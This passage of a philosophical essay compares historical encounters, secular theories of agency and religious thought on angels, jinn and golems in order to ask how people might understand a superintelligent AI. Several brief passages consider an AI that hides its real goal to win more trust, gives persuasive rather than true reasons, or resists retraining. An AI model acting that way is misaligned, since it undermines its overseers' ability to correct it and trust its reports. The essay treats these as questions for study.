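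Lear took the sentence almost literally. He argued that nothing happened because nothing could any longer count as the sort of event that made up a Crow life. That life had revolved around hunting and war, and warriors showed courage through acts with precise meanings. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle was declaring that he would not retreat past it. In the 1880s the Crow settled on a reduced reservation, and the United States government no longer allowed war between tribes. A man could still push a stick into the earth, but this would not be planting a coup-stick, because there was no battle line to mark. A beaten warrior knows what he has lost and what winning would have been, but in Lear's view the Crow had lost the setting in which winning and losing meant anything, an extreme case of conceptual disruption.

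Plenty Coups also had a reason to carry on. As a boy he had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm felled every tree but one, the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took this as advice to learn from the whites and survive. Lear called the resulting hope radical because the Crow did not yet have the concepts to describe the good life they hoped for.

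The evidence for this is thin because it depends on one remark, which reached Linderman through interpreters and signs. Plenty Coups might have said "nothing happened" because he was grieving or did not want to discuss it. Lear accepted this and said he was asking what Plenty Coups could have meant. His argument therefore describes a way a culture could break down but does not prove that the Crow went through it.

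Much happened after the buffalo went. Plenty Coups farmed, kept a store and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear could answer that these acts were part of a new life with new standards, but the old standards partly survived. During the Second World War a Crow soldier, Joe Medicine Crow, touched an enemy, disarmed him, led a war party and took horses from a German camp. His elders recognised these as the deeds traditionally required of a war chief. The concept of a war chief applied again after two generations of disuse, in a war that nobody in the 1880s could have foreseen.

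Praise for Plenty Coups also raises a political objection, because it can make cooperation look wise and resistance look like a failure of imagination. The Crow kept some of their land partly because they had been useful allies of the United States against the Sioux, and a nation already fighting the army could not make the same choice.

Despite these objections, Lear identified a danger that the question "did they think he was a god?" leaves out. A people could understand a stronger party perfectly well and still find that their own most important acts had lost their meaning. Ministers who vote on a water plan they cannot judge may be in that position.

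### Cargo cults

Twentieth-century observers called dozens of movements in Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji, "cargo cults". In the popular version, islanders saw aircraft unload supplies during the Second World War and built bamboo airstrips to attract more. In *Cargo Cult* (1993), the anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom traced the term to a 1945 colonial news magazine, which printed it as a warning about what natives might do if whites treated them too liberally.

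Some Melanesians did use ritual to seek European goods. Peter Lawrence documented this around Madang, in New Guinea, in *Road Belong Cargo* (1964), and explained that people there already believed gods had given humans every useful thing. But officials and journalists applied the label "cargo cult" just as readily to tax refusal, new churches and campaigns for self-government, which let them treat a political demand as a mistake about where goods come from. Many anthropologists have since dropped the term or use it only with warnings. Its history, like the legend of Cortés, shows how the stronger party can misunderstand the weaker one and then write the account that others read.

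### How far the comparison goes

Hawaiians and Mexica both first understood the strangers through categories they already had, much as people in the story experiments fell back on a humanlike God. These categories were looser than the European translations suggest, and people changed them as they learned more. In both places the strangers also entered existing rivalries. If Kane is right, Kalaniopu'u wanted Cook's guns to use against Maui. Tlaxcala certainly wanted Cortés as an ally against Tenochtitlan. Groups that never agree on what a superintelligence is might likewise compete to have it on their side.

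The comparison weakens because Cook and Cortés were human. They wanted food, gold, safety and allies, as any chief could recognise, and their advantages were equipment and knowledge of the wider world. Townsend insists that the gap was in technology, not intelligence, and the conduct of the war supports her. Mexica warriors saw how a crossbow worked, made longer spears to reach horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not take aim. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no powder for it. When a Spanish catapult threw its stone almost straight up, they enjoyed the quarrel that followed. They could revise their ideas quickly because they could follow what the Spaniards were doing. Watching closely might teach people much less about an opponent that was also better at thinking.

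Bargaining also depended on the strangers having ordinary human needs. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan relied on their hosts for every meal, and when the city stopped feeding them, a resident recalled, their horses ate the straw mats off the floor. A superintelligence might at first depend on people for electricity and repairs, giving them something to bargain with. These histories offer no evidence of how long that dependence would last, because Cortés never stopped needing food.

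## Secular accounts of agency and whether they extend beyond the human

Hawaiians and Mexica never seem to have doubted that the strangers, whatever they were, wanted things and acted to get them, but people dispute whether machines do even that. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes something an agent without relying on gods or souls. Most had adult humans in mind, and their accounts run into different problems when the agent is far more capable than any human.

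### Acting for a reason

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief cause what they do. A man comes home and flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. He may have had other reasons to flip it, but the one he acted on is the one that caused him to do so. Without knowing it, he also alerts a burglar. Davidson counted flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar as a single action under different descriptions. The man acted intentionally under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting a burglar".

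This account sets no upper limit on an agent's ability. A system with millions of accurate beliefs could act for a reason just as the man at the switch does. But to know why it acted, people need the description under which it acted intentionally, which they may lack. Engineers who watch the cabinet's water-planning system sign contracts could be like a visitor who has never heard of electric light and sees a man press a bump on the wall.

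Davidson later argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature must also have language to have beliefs, because believing something requires understanding that one might be wrong. This requirement rules out dogs more clearly than it rules out a machine that can discuss its own mistakes.

### Predicting an agent by assuming it is sensible

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, based his account on prediction rather than on causes inside the agent. He defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", a definition Christian List (2021) quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Taking this stance means attributing beliefs and goals to a thing and expecting it to act sensibly on them. The stance works for people, animals and chess computers, but it adds nothing for a volcano, which physics explains better.

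The last step becomes difficult when a system reasons much better than people do, because people judge what is sensible by what they would do themselves. They can still predict results, as when the cabinet expects the taps to keep running but cannot guess which contracts the system will want next year. Dennett's definition allows for degrees, so this limited predictability may be enough to make the system an agent, though it gives a minister little help in anticipating the system's decisions.

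A worse problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. One would expect three successful water plans both from a system that aims to supply water and from one that aims to be trusted with a fourth plan. When a human official does well three times, colleagues can infer the official's motives from what they know of human ambition, but they have no such knowledge of a new kind of mind.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett also imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human movements without crediting anyone with a mind. He thought they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same order by telephone or by letter, and only someone who sees it as an order can see what the different movements have in common. If Dennett was right, a superintelligence that treated people as mere matter would overlook a fact about them, but it would not have to care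 about that fact.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) revises Dennett's test by treating successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This matters for superhuman agents because such a system could be too complicated for any human to interpret. Dennett does not specify who has to do the predicting, so it is unclear whether that system would be an agent under his definition. On List's view, it could be an agent even if people lacked the evidence.

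### Organisations as agents

List's own account, which he developed with the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, covers agents other than individual humans. An intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on these representations. Companies, courts and states can meet these conditions. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its aims, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that when the best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, people have provisional grounds for believing it is one. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not qualify, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

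List and Pettit argue formally that a company's beliefs depend on its members' beliefs but are not simply those beliefs added together. Suppose a board of three agrees to build a desalination plant if, and only if, demand will grow, the price is affordable and the coast can absorb the brine. Each member doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, which commits the board to building the plant, although every member thinks it should not be built.

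List describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware". On this view, societies have lived with artificial agents for centuries. Electronic agents can be more independent of people than a company, which cannot act unless some of its members do. List sees no need for an equivalent voting result to show that a machine is distinct from its designers. The designers helped cause the machine's beliefs, as parents help cause their children's, but the machine's beliefs do not consist of the designers' beliefs.

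He also argues that such a system could have free will in the ordinary sense that courts use. It would need to be an intentional agent, have more than one course of action open to it, and act as it does because of its own beliefs and goals. A competent adult usually meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. Being hard to predict would not make a superintelligence any freer, because unpredictability is not one of the conditions.

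Responsibility requires more than agency. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List would fill such gaps by holding the organisation itself responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the relevant information and controls what it does. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it met the same conditions or legal representatives took on full responsibility. The water-planning system would probably have the information and the control, but its capacity for moral judgement is harder to establish.

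Pettit's account requires an agent to be "conversable", meaning that people can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. A superintelligence strains this part of the account most, because its real reasons might be too complicated for anyone to follow, and it might choose the simpler ones it offers because they persuade. List considers the worry that organisations are conversable only because their members are, and replies that it does not matter how an agent comes to be conversable. That is reasonable for deciding whether something is a moral agent. But the how matters more to people trying to hold the agent to account, who can question a company's employees separately and compare their answers.

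### Kant's rational beings

Immanuel Kant had non-human persons in mind from the start. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he speculated that the inhabitants of Jupiter or Saturn might see Newton as humans see an ape. Thirty years later, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he held that the moral law binds all rational beings, of which humans are one kind. For Kant, a rational being can act on principles and ask whether everyone could act on them. Such a being has dignity, and nobody may treat it merely as a means.

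For Kant, dignity does not come in degrees, so a far more intelligent being would count the same as a human. Unlike the other three accounts, his therefore covers what two very unequal agents owe each other. He also described an ideal community, the kingdom of ends, whose members obey laws that they themselves make. Only a being with no needs and unlimited power could be its head, subject to nobody else's will. A machine that ran on electricity would have needs, so it would be an ordinary member.

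But for Kant, reason includes morality. A system far more intelligent than Newton would not be a person in his sense if it did not care whether it could justify its plans to others. Its behaviour alone would not show whether it cared. Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. To a customer, he looks the same as a shopkeeper who charges fairly out of duty.

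### Davidson, Nagel and the limits of human concepts

To apply any of these accounts, people have to work out at least roughly what an agent thinks. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that there is a limit to how badly they can fail. He rejected the idea that other beings might divide up the world with concepts that have no counterpart in ours. He took speakers to share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate, and he asked what would justify calling it a language.

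Davidson considered two ways an alien language might express a conceptual scheme. It might organise the world, in which case it has to pick out objects or events, just as organising a closet means arranging the things in it. Davidson thought this would make it very like our language. The other possibility is that its sentences fit the evidence. Davidson held that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

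Donald Davidson thought we cannot understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true without translating it. He relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for German to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence, so nobody could complete the statement without a translation.

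Davidson then turned to languages we can translate in part. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, and we can begin only by assuming that she is right about most things. If a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he probably uses the word differently than we do. Philosophers call this policy *charity*, and Davidson thought interpreters must follow it. A word that resists translation stands out only because we understand the words around it. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

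Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be truths humans can never conceive. He imagined people whose minds stay permanently at the level of a nine-year-old and who could never conceive some truths, for example in mathematics. Other beings might exceed us as we exceed these people. Nagel thought it "crazily self-important" to suppose that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out his argument.

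Edward objects that Nagel shows why his own view is natural but never addresses Davidson's reasons for resisting it, including the appeal to Tarski. Edward also thinks the two views are compatible. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign, and the players show on the board how the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. The explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as king and move, but the child cannot follow it and never will. Similarly, superior beings might know things that someone could state in English but no human could understand. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) is more critical of Davidson, and uses his own work to argue that his step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" depends on an equivocation.

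The water plan resembles the chess game. Its contracts use ordinary words, and the engineers understand each contract they examine. But the adults at the chessboard understand the explanation and can vouch for it, whereas only the machine can tell whether the plain-language version of its plan is faithful. Davidson imagined a similar case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. If a Saturnian tells us he is translating Plutonian, we should wonder whether we have understood him correctly. Davidson used this case to dismiss an objection about imaginary languages, but ministers who received a machine's summary of its own reasoning would face the problem in practice.

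If Davidson is right, people who can interpret what an agent says must already share many beliefs with it, even if they can predict it only in part. This is limited reassurance, because the shared beliefs need not be the important ones. Ministers and a machine might agree about rainfall, concrete and arithmetic while the ministers misunderstand the one goal that shaped the plan.

Nagel's example suggests that the unpredictable part could remain unpredictable however much we study it, although it does not show that such a part exists. It also shows that we can recognize an agent without fully understanding it. A nine-year-old knows that her parents are agents and predicts much of what they do, even if she does not understand why they remortgaged the house.

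Neither argument rules out an agent with which people share nothing. Davidson concludes that we would have no grounds for calling it an agent, but this does not show that it could not exist or affect us. People would presumably attribute its effects to chance or to natural causes such as the weather.

### Options that nobody could have asked for

Even a machine that wanted to do as people wished might struggle to apply their wishes. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". Because no human can give an example of an option that no human could conceive, he instead imagines humans who must do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it.

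In one of his seven short memoirs, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study anything else, so they can do nothing when disease strikes the colonies. In another, the humans have learned to take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes the humans are too slow. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm.

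Tighter rules prevent such disasters but also most of the good the humans could do. Humans who may only give information, like the AI that only answers questions, can tell ants where food is but cannot explain a fungus to them. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away but cannot use an antifungal drug. Under a looser rule, the humans may do anything except alter the anthill, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave the earth.

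In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It accelerates some ants to near the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree about whether ants would want this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants who could understand it would no longer be the same creatures. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

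The argument depends on the gap being as large as the one between humans and ants, but Conitzer suggests that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind. They may expect an AI that is superior only in some respects, or one whose decisions people could still follow with effort and help. He doubts that humans can understand everything important, noting that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. This example partly weakens his case, since physicists use the theory to make very accurate predictions.

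Unlike ants, people also have general words, so they can ask a machine to do nothing they would object to if they understood it, without knowing which actions that rules out. The request leaves the decision to something like the ant council, but it at least lets people state the problem. Conitzer's argument is therefore strongest against a machine that thinks in a better way than people do. A machine that is only faster, or runs as more copies, would be closer to Edward's chess players.

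Conitzer describes the task of directing a superintelligence well as "philosophy-complete", meaning that it might require solving every problem in philosophy. One of these is whether moral facts exist. If they do, a superintelligence might be better than people at discovering them. He asks what people would do if the right course turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

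### Naturalism and humanism

Whether people extend agency beyond humans depends partly on which secular worldview they hold, and two that often go together give different answers. One is *naturalism*, the view that minds are part of nature and can be explained in the same way as everything else. Dennett, in a passage List quotes, described a person as an assembly of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If cells can make up a mind, it is hard to see why other mindless parts could not, or why the best minds should be human. Naturalists can therefore recognise a superintelligence without believing in anything supernatural. But naturalism gives no guidance about who should obey whom, because the fact that one agent is more capable than another does not imply that it should be obeyed.

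*Humanism* bases value or authority on human beings, and usually on human reason. The Amsterdam Declaration of 2022, Humanists International's statement of principles, grounds morality in the ability of living things to suffer and flourish, and holds that morality needs no source outside humanity. A superintelligence would test both claims, because it might not be alive, and its moral advice, though from outside humanity, might be better than any human's.

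If human authority rests on reason, a much better reasoner seems to have a stronger claim to authority. A humanist could borrow Kant's answer that reason gives every being that has it the same standing, however much it has. Alternatively, humans might have authority over human affairs because the lives affected are their own. A town can keep the right to choose its mayor even if the next town would choose better. This second argument holds up better against a superintelligence because it does not depend on humans being the best judges. It would also justify the Emirati cabinet's insistence that authority remain "firmly human", for which the cabinet's statement gives no such reason. It would not permit humans to ignore a machine's interests, if the machine had any.

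### AI as a market, a bureaucracy or a normal technology

Some social scientists and computer scientists think that much of this discussion misunderstands present AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the discourse about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They argue that these models give people access to information that others have accumulated, and compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add that it is a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

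The comparison with markets has a lot in its favour. A price can reflect what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and no official could work it out from scratch. A large bureaucracy likewise makes decisions that no single employee fully understands. People live with both without worshipping them or wondering whether they feel pain, and governments have long regulated them. If the water-planning system is the same kind of thing, the cabinet's situation is less new than it looks, since ministers could never check the grain market's prices either.

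Economists often explain bureaucracies, such as firms and government agencies, by what they believe and want, but they do not usually explain markets this way. According to List's argument, some bureaucracies are agents, so an AI system's resemblance to a bureaucracy would be a reason to think that it might be an agent too.

The sceptics' description also fits some AI systems better than others. It suits a model that answers a question from what it learned in training. But by 2026, developers were also putting models inside software that lets them run programs, read the results and try again with little human involvement. Unlike a library, such a system can detect that its first answer failed and look for another. If it keeps track of what it has tried, works towards a target and changes its approach, it meets List's three conditions, even if a person set the target. Because people still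 set most targets, Farrell and Shalizi's denial that the models are self-motivated is more convincing than the broader denial that they are agents.

The Riemann proof raises a further difficulty because it was not part of the information people had already accumulated. Farrell and colleagues could answer that mathematicians had accumulated the methods, and that markets also produce prices that no trader knew beforehand. This reply is fair, but it requires "access to information" to include the discovery of new mathematics, and a technology that makes discoveries is much less like print.

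Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects. They present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also point out that modern people differ from ancient ones mainly in knowledge and tools rather than biology. This gives them an answer to Conitzer, because the weaker party would be humans equipped with every AI they could control, and ants have nothing similar.

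*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, argues that the case for treating AI as normal technology moves too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because something can spread slowly and still be new in kind. The systems of 2026 give more reason to doubt the claim of continuity than the prediction of gradual effects, which nobody can check yet. The recommendation to treat AI as a tool depends on both claims. It is good advice while people can judge AI's work, and following it may help them remain able to do so, but it would give ministers little help with a plan that they could not judge.

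The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position between the two sides. List reports that he suggested in 2023 that current AI is a new kind of agent that acts without being intelligent in the way humans are. The computer scientists Peter Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas instead expect people to look back on the most advanced models of 2024 as the first examples of artificial general intelligence. The Riemann proof counts against Floridi if intelligence means solving hard problems, but not if it means understanding as a person does, since a machine could prove the theorem without that understanding. Whether a machine understands in this sense could affect what people owe it, but would matter much less to anyone trying to predict or control it, since a system could run a country's water supply without understanding thirst.

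The comparison with bureaucracies is least reliable on control. A ministry depends on people who get tired, talk to journalists, refuse orders and give evidence in court. Governments have relied on such people when investigating failures, as in the inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. If copies of one program did all the ministry's work, investigators could still read its records, but they would have no employees to question.

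## Superhuman intelligences in Christian, Jewish and Islamic thought

Jewish, Christian and Muslim scholars began with scriptures in which humans already share the world with cleverer or stronger creatures, whereas secular philosophers mostly began with adult humans and then asked how far their accounts applied to more capable beings. God made these creatures, which include angels and jinn, and they have limits and duties of their own. By the end of the Middle Ages, scholars had argued at length about what such creatures could know, whether they could turn evil and what people owed them.

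### Aquinas on the minds of angels

The best-known account of angels is in *Summa Theologiae*, which the Italian friar Thomas Aquinas began in about 1265. He accepted on the Bible's authority that angels exist, and used philosophy to work out how a mind without a body could know anything.

Aquinas thought that people get their ideas through the senses. Someone who has seen enough horses forms an idea of what a horse is. An angel has no senses, so God gives it its ideas when he creates it. God knows everything through his own essence alone, and the closer a mind is to God, the more each of its ideas covers, so higher angels need fewer ideas. Aquinas compared this to the way quick people can grasp a great deal from very little, while others need every detail explained. An angel's general idea still shows it each individual distinctly, unlike the general idea of a person who knows only that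 Socrates is an animal and so knows him poorly.

Angels also do not reason step by step. A person who knows the axioms of geometry still has to derive the theorems, but an angel sees what follows from a truth as soon as it sees the truth. In Bostrom's terms, this makes angelic thought better in quality as well as faster.

In Aquinas's account, even the highest angel is ignorant of some things. It can be certain of what must happen, such as tomorrow's sunrise. It can also forecast what usually happens, as a doctor forecasts a recovery, and does so better than any doctor because it understands causes more deeply. But it cannot foresee chance events. Nor can it know secret thoughts, although angels and demons can infer a good deal from a face or a pulse. What a person chooses to think about depends on the will, which only God can see into. By the same reasoning, an angel could guess but not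 know what someone will freely decide.

Aquinas had to explain how an angel could do wrong. An adulterer knows that adultery is wrong, but desire makes a particular act look good to him. An angel has no passions to mislead it, but it can still choose something good while ignoring the proper way to pursue it. According to Aquinas, the devil wanted to be like God, which is a good thing to want, but wanted to achieve it by his own power.

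Aquinas thought an angel never changes its mind after that first choice, because people reconsider when they notice something they had missed, and an angel misses nothing that bears on its choice. The Franciscan John Duns Scotus, who wrote a generation later, disagreed. According to *The Angelic Will*, he held that the demons committed many sins and could have repented after each one, until God decreed otherwise. Valentin Braekman, in a study of the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez, points out that Aquinas himself presents the demons' stubbornness primarily as a punishment. So even medieval theologians never agreed that a superior mind must be inflexible.

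### The separate intellects

Aquinas drew on Muslim philosophers who had inferred similar beings from astronomy. Aristotle had argued that immaterial movers keep the heavenly spheres turning. Avicenna (Ibn Sina), a Persian physician and philosopher who died in 1037, arranged these movers in a chain that begins with an intellect proceeding from God. By thinking about God and itself, this first intellect produces a second intellect and the outermost sphere, and the process continues down to a tenth intellect. The tenth, called the active intellect, gives earthly things their forms and supplies general concepts to human minds prepared by study. Avicenna identified the intellects with angels, as the Jewish philosopher Maimonides did in the following century.

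Avicenna held that a higher being never acts for the sake of a lower one, so the higher intellects he described benefit people without aiming to. Aquinas's angels are more closely involved in human affairs. Some philosophers thought that such minds know individual things only through general causes, as an astronomer can calculate an eclipse without observing it. Aquinas replied that the astronomer still does not know that the eclipse is happening now, and that angels could not guard people without knowing them individually.

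Averroes (Ibn Rushd, d. 1198) proposed that all humans think with a single shared intellect, and that each person contributes only mental images. Aquinas attacked this view in a treatise of 1270. He argued that a person does not think just because a separate intellect works on his images, any more than a wall sees because someone's eye takes in its colour. The objection applies fairly well to the cabinet with the water plan. Ministers who give a machine facts and preferences and then adopt its conclusion have supplied the material for a judgement, but it is hard to say that they have made the judgement themselves.

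### How far an AI resembles an angel

Someone who believes in angels already accepts that a created being can have a mind far above the human level. They could admit that a machine is much cleverer than any human without feeling pressure to worship it, and they would not assume that it must be good. Aquinas's devil is one of the most intelligent beings God made, and his fall did not come from a mistake in reasoning. Many AI researchers fear something close to this, a machine that reasons perfectly well towards a goal that leaves out other things of value.

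In a 2024 essay for Public Discourse, a philosopher who taught a university seminar on Aquinas's angels describes two further likenesses between chatbots and angels. A chatbot delivers a finished answer almost at once, much as an angel grasps a truth without working towards it. The second likeness concerns speech. Aquinas held that the angel Gabriel did not really speak when he appeared to Mary, because speech requires a living body, but produced sounds resembling speech so that she could understand him.

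The similarity in speed has weakened since then, because many newer systems write out long chains of intermediate steps and correct themselves as they go. The enormous first version of the Riemann proof was very unlike seeing a truth at a glance.

Aquinas held that an angel's ideas come from God and do not depend on the things they represent, whereas a language model learns from records that people made of the world. He also held that no two angels belong to the same species, since only matter can distinguish several members of one kind. A program runs on matter, and its owner can make a thousand copies of it. Aquinas thought an angel's first choice was permanent because the angel had nothing left to learn about it, but developers can change a model's goals by retraining it. A very capable machine might still resist retraining, but because new goals would get in the way of its present ones.

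The essay concludes that present AI has neither intellect nor will. On this view, a language model does not try to understand the world and has no purposes of its own, so its output is no more speech than an echo in a cave is. The author began as a sceptic and worried that this was only prejudice in favour of creatures like us. Studying angels was meant to correct for that prejudice, because a theory that attributes minds to bodiless spirits can't be accused of favouring beings with bodies. This is a fair test of the theory, but the comparison with an echo is weak. An echo only repeats what someone shouted, whereas a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from a language model would be something nobody had said before.

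*From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (Haselager, 2024) adds AI to the old ranking of animals, humans and angels. Haselager treats smartness, the ability to solve problems, and understanding, the grasp of what the problems are about, as separate dimensions. He thinks AI has advanced quickly in smartness but not at all in understanding. As evidence, he describes a 2020 chat in which he told a program called Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers, and Kuki suggested looking for them on a hand. Haselager takes this to reveal how language models work, but it shows little about them because Kuki relied largely on replies that its developer had written by hand. His distinction does not depend on the example. It allows for smartness without understanding, which medieval writers had no reason to consider because the superior minds they wrote about always understood. Unlike most theologians,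 Haselager accepts that scientists might one day build a machine that understands.

### Jinn as accountable neighbours

In the Qur'an, God makes humans from clay and jinn from fire. Jinn are usually invisible, and some have powers that people lack. When King Solomon asks who can bring him the Queen of Sheba's throne, a powerful jinn offers to fetch it before he can rise from his seat. But a human with knowledge of scripture outdoes the jinn by bringing it in the blink of an eye.

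Jinn also answer to God for what they do. According to the Qur'an, God created jinn and humans to worship him and will judge both. In the chapter named after them, a group of jinn overhear a recitation, accept it and say that some of them are righteous and others are not. Muslim jurists took these passages literally, assigned duties to jinn and worked out the legal consequences. In the fourteenth century, al-Shibli collected opinions on whether a human may marry a jinn and whether a prayer is valid when a jinn leads it.

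Two stories in the Qur'an treat ability and rank as separate. In the first, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and Iblis, the future devil, refuses, saying he is better because he was made from fire and Adam from clay. God condemns him for this. In the second, jinn labour for Solomon on great buildings. When he dies leaning on his staff, the jinn keep working because they think he is watching, until a small creature gnaws through the staff and his body falls. According to the passage, they would not have continued such humiliating work if they had known what was hidden. But Solomon controlled the jinn through power God had granted him, so the story doesn't show how people could control a machine.

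Jinn resemble AI in some ways that angels do not. They belong to the physical world, vary in character and sometimes work for people. But no human made them, and God has given them a revelation to obey or reject. To extend their status to a machine, a scholar would have to show that it could understand such a revelation and be answerable for its response. Muslim jurists ordinarily make reason a condition of religious duty, and it is unclear whether a machine that merely reasons well in practice would meet that condition.

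Religious authorities have concentrated on a more immediate question, how AI should be used in issuing religious rulings. In August 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues these rulings, hosted an international conference in Cairo on training muftis in the age of AI. The Egyptian position is that AI can help a mufti but not replace him. This treats AI as a tool, and leaves open how Muslims should understand a machine that acted as an independent agent, like a jinn.

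### The golem and the quorum

Jewish tradition has a closer parallel to a manufactured agent. According to the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the fourth-century rabbi Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira spoke to the man and, getting no answer, concluded that one of his colleagues had made him. He told the man to return to dust. Jews later called such a being a golem.

Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked in a responsum, a written answer to a legal question, whether a golem could count towards the ten men whom Jewish law requires for public prayer. People said that his ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, had made one. In the golem's favour, Ashkenazi cited a saying that whoever raises an orphan is like its parent, which suggested that the righteous might be like parents to what they create. Against it, he cited Rabbi Zeira, who had destroyed a golem. He did not consider this murder,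 because he read a verse in Genesis as forbidding only the killing of a human formed inside a human. But he reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the golem if it had a use, and counting towards the ten would have been a use. He concluded that a golem does not count.

His son, Jacob Emden, gave a different reason. A golem has no understanding, so it is an animal in human shape.

The two arguments lead to the same answer for a mute golem, but not for a machine that can talk. Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis would exclude any machine, however intelligent, because no machine forms inside a human being. Emden's argument would have to be made afresh, since a chatbot would easily have passed Rabbi Zeira's test. A rabbi who followed Emden would need another way to tell whether the machine understood.

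The golem is usually strong and stupid, so it is not a model of a superior mind. But Emden recorded a story in which Elijah destroyed his golem because he feared what it might do to the world. When scientists at Rehovot in Israel built a new computer in 1965, the historian Gershom Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. He ended his speech by asking the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

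### Why the Vatican denies that AI thinks

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is the most detailed religious statement on whether a machine can have a mind. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture issued the note, and Pope Francis approved it. The note grants that AI often equals or surpasses people in speed and skill and can find solutions its programmers did not foresee, but it denies that AI can think.

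The argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence". Engineers use the word for the ability to give suitable responses, however a system produces them. The standard example is the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. The Church uses the word for something that belongs to a whole person. Following Aquinas, the note distinguishes *ratio*, the step-by-step process of reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. Human intelligence involves both, along with loving, choosing and wanting to know what is true and good. A machine's calculations can resemble *ratio*, but on this view they involve no *intellectus*, so even a machine that always reached the correct conclusion would not grasp its truth.

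This explains why no achievement counts against the doctrine. According to a footnote, even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be one more impressive output. The main text is a little less absolute, saying that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

The Vatican gives great weight to the body, arguing that people learn from illness, an embrace and sunsets, while AI has no body and works only with data. This seems to fit awkwardly with Aquinas, whose angels have no bodies yet understand more than humans do. Lacking a body therefore cannot be enough to rule out understanding. A Thomist could reply that humans reach understanding through their bodies and angels receive it from God, while a machine can do neither. That reply depends on a further claim, that matter cannot grasp a truth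 by itself. Readers who accept this claim have a principled reason to deny that a computer understands. For a naturalist who rejects it, the Vatican's examples describe how humans come to understand but don't explain why nothing else could.

The doctrine has clearer consequences for responsibility. It holds that only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person has a conscience and freely accepts the results of a decision. People who use AI remain responsible for the power they delegate to it, and in its note the Vatican asks that someone be accountable at every stage. The Vatican also acknowledges that AI systems may act in ways no human can reconstruct, and that human control over them may diminish as they learn more independently. But it maintains that they still pursue goals people assigned. On this view, the ministers would be fully responsible for the water plan, though the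 doctrine would not help them decide whether to accept it.

Human dignity, by contrast, comes from being created in God's image, whatever a person's abilities, so an unconscious patient or an unborn child has as much of it as a physicist. A superintelligence could therefore outperform everyone without lowering anyone's worth. The same principle underlies the note's criticism of transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from biological limits, and of posthumanists, who expect it to change people until they are no longer truly human. In the Vatican's view, both groups treat the body as an obstacle, although it is part of the person.

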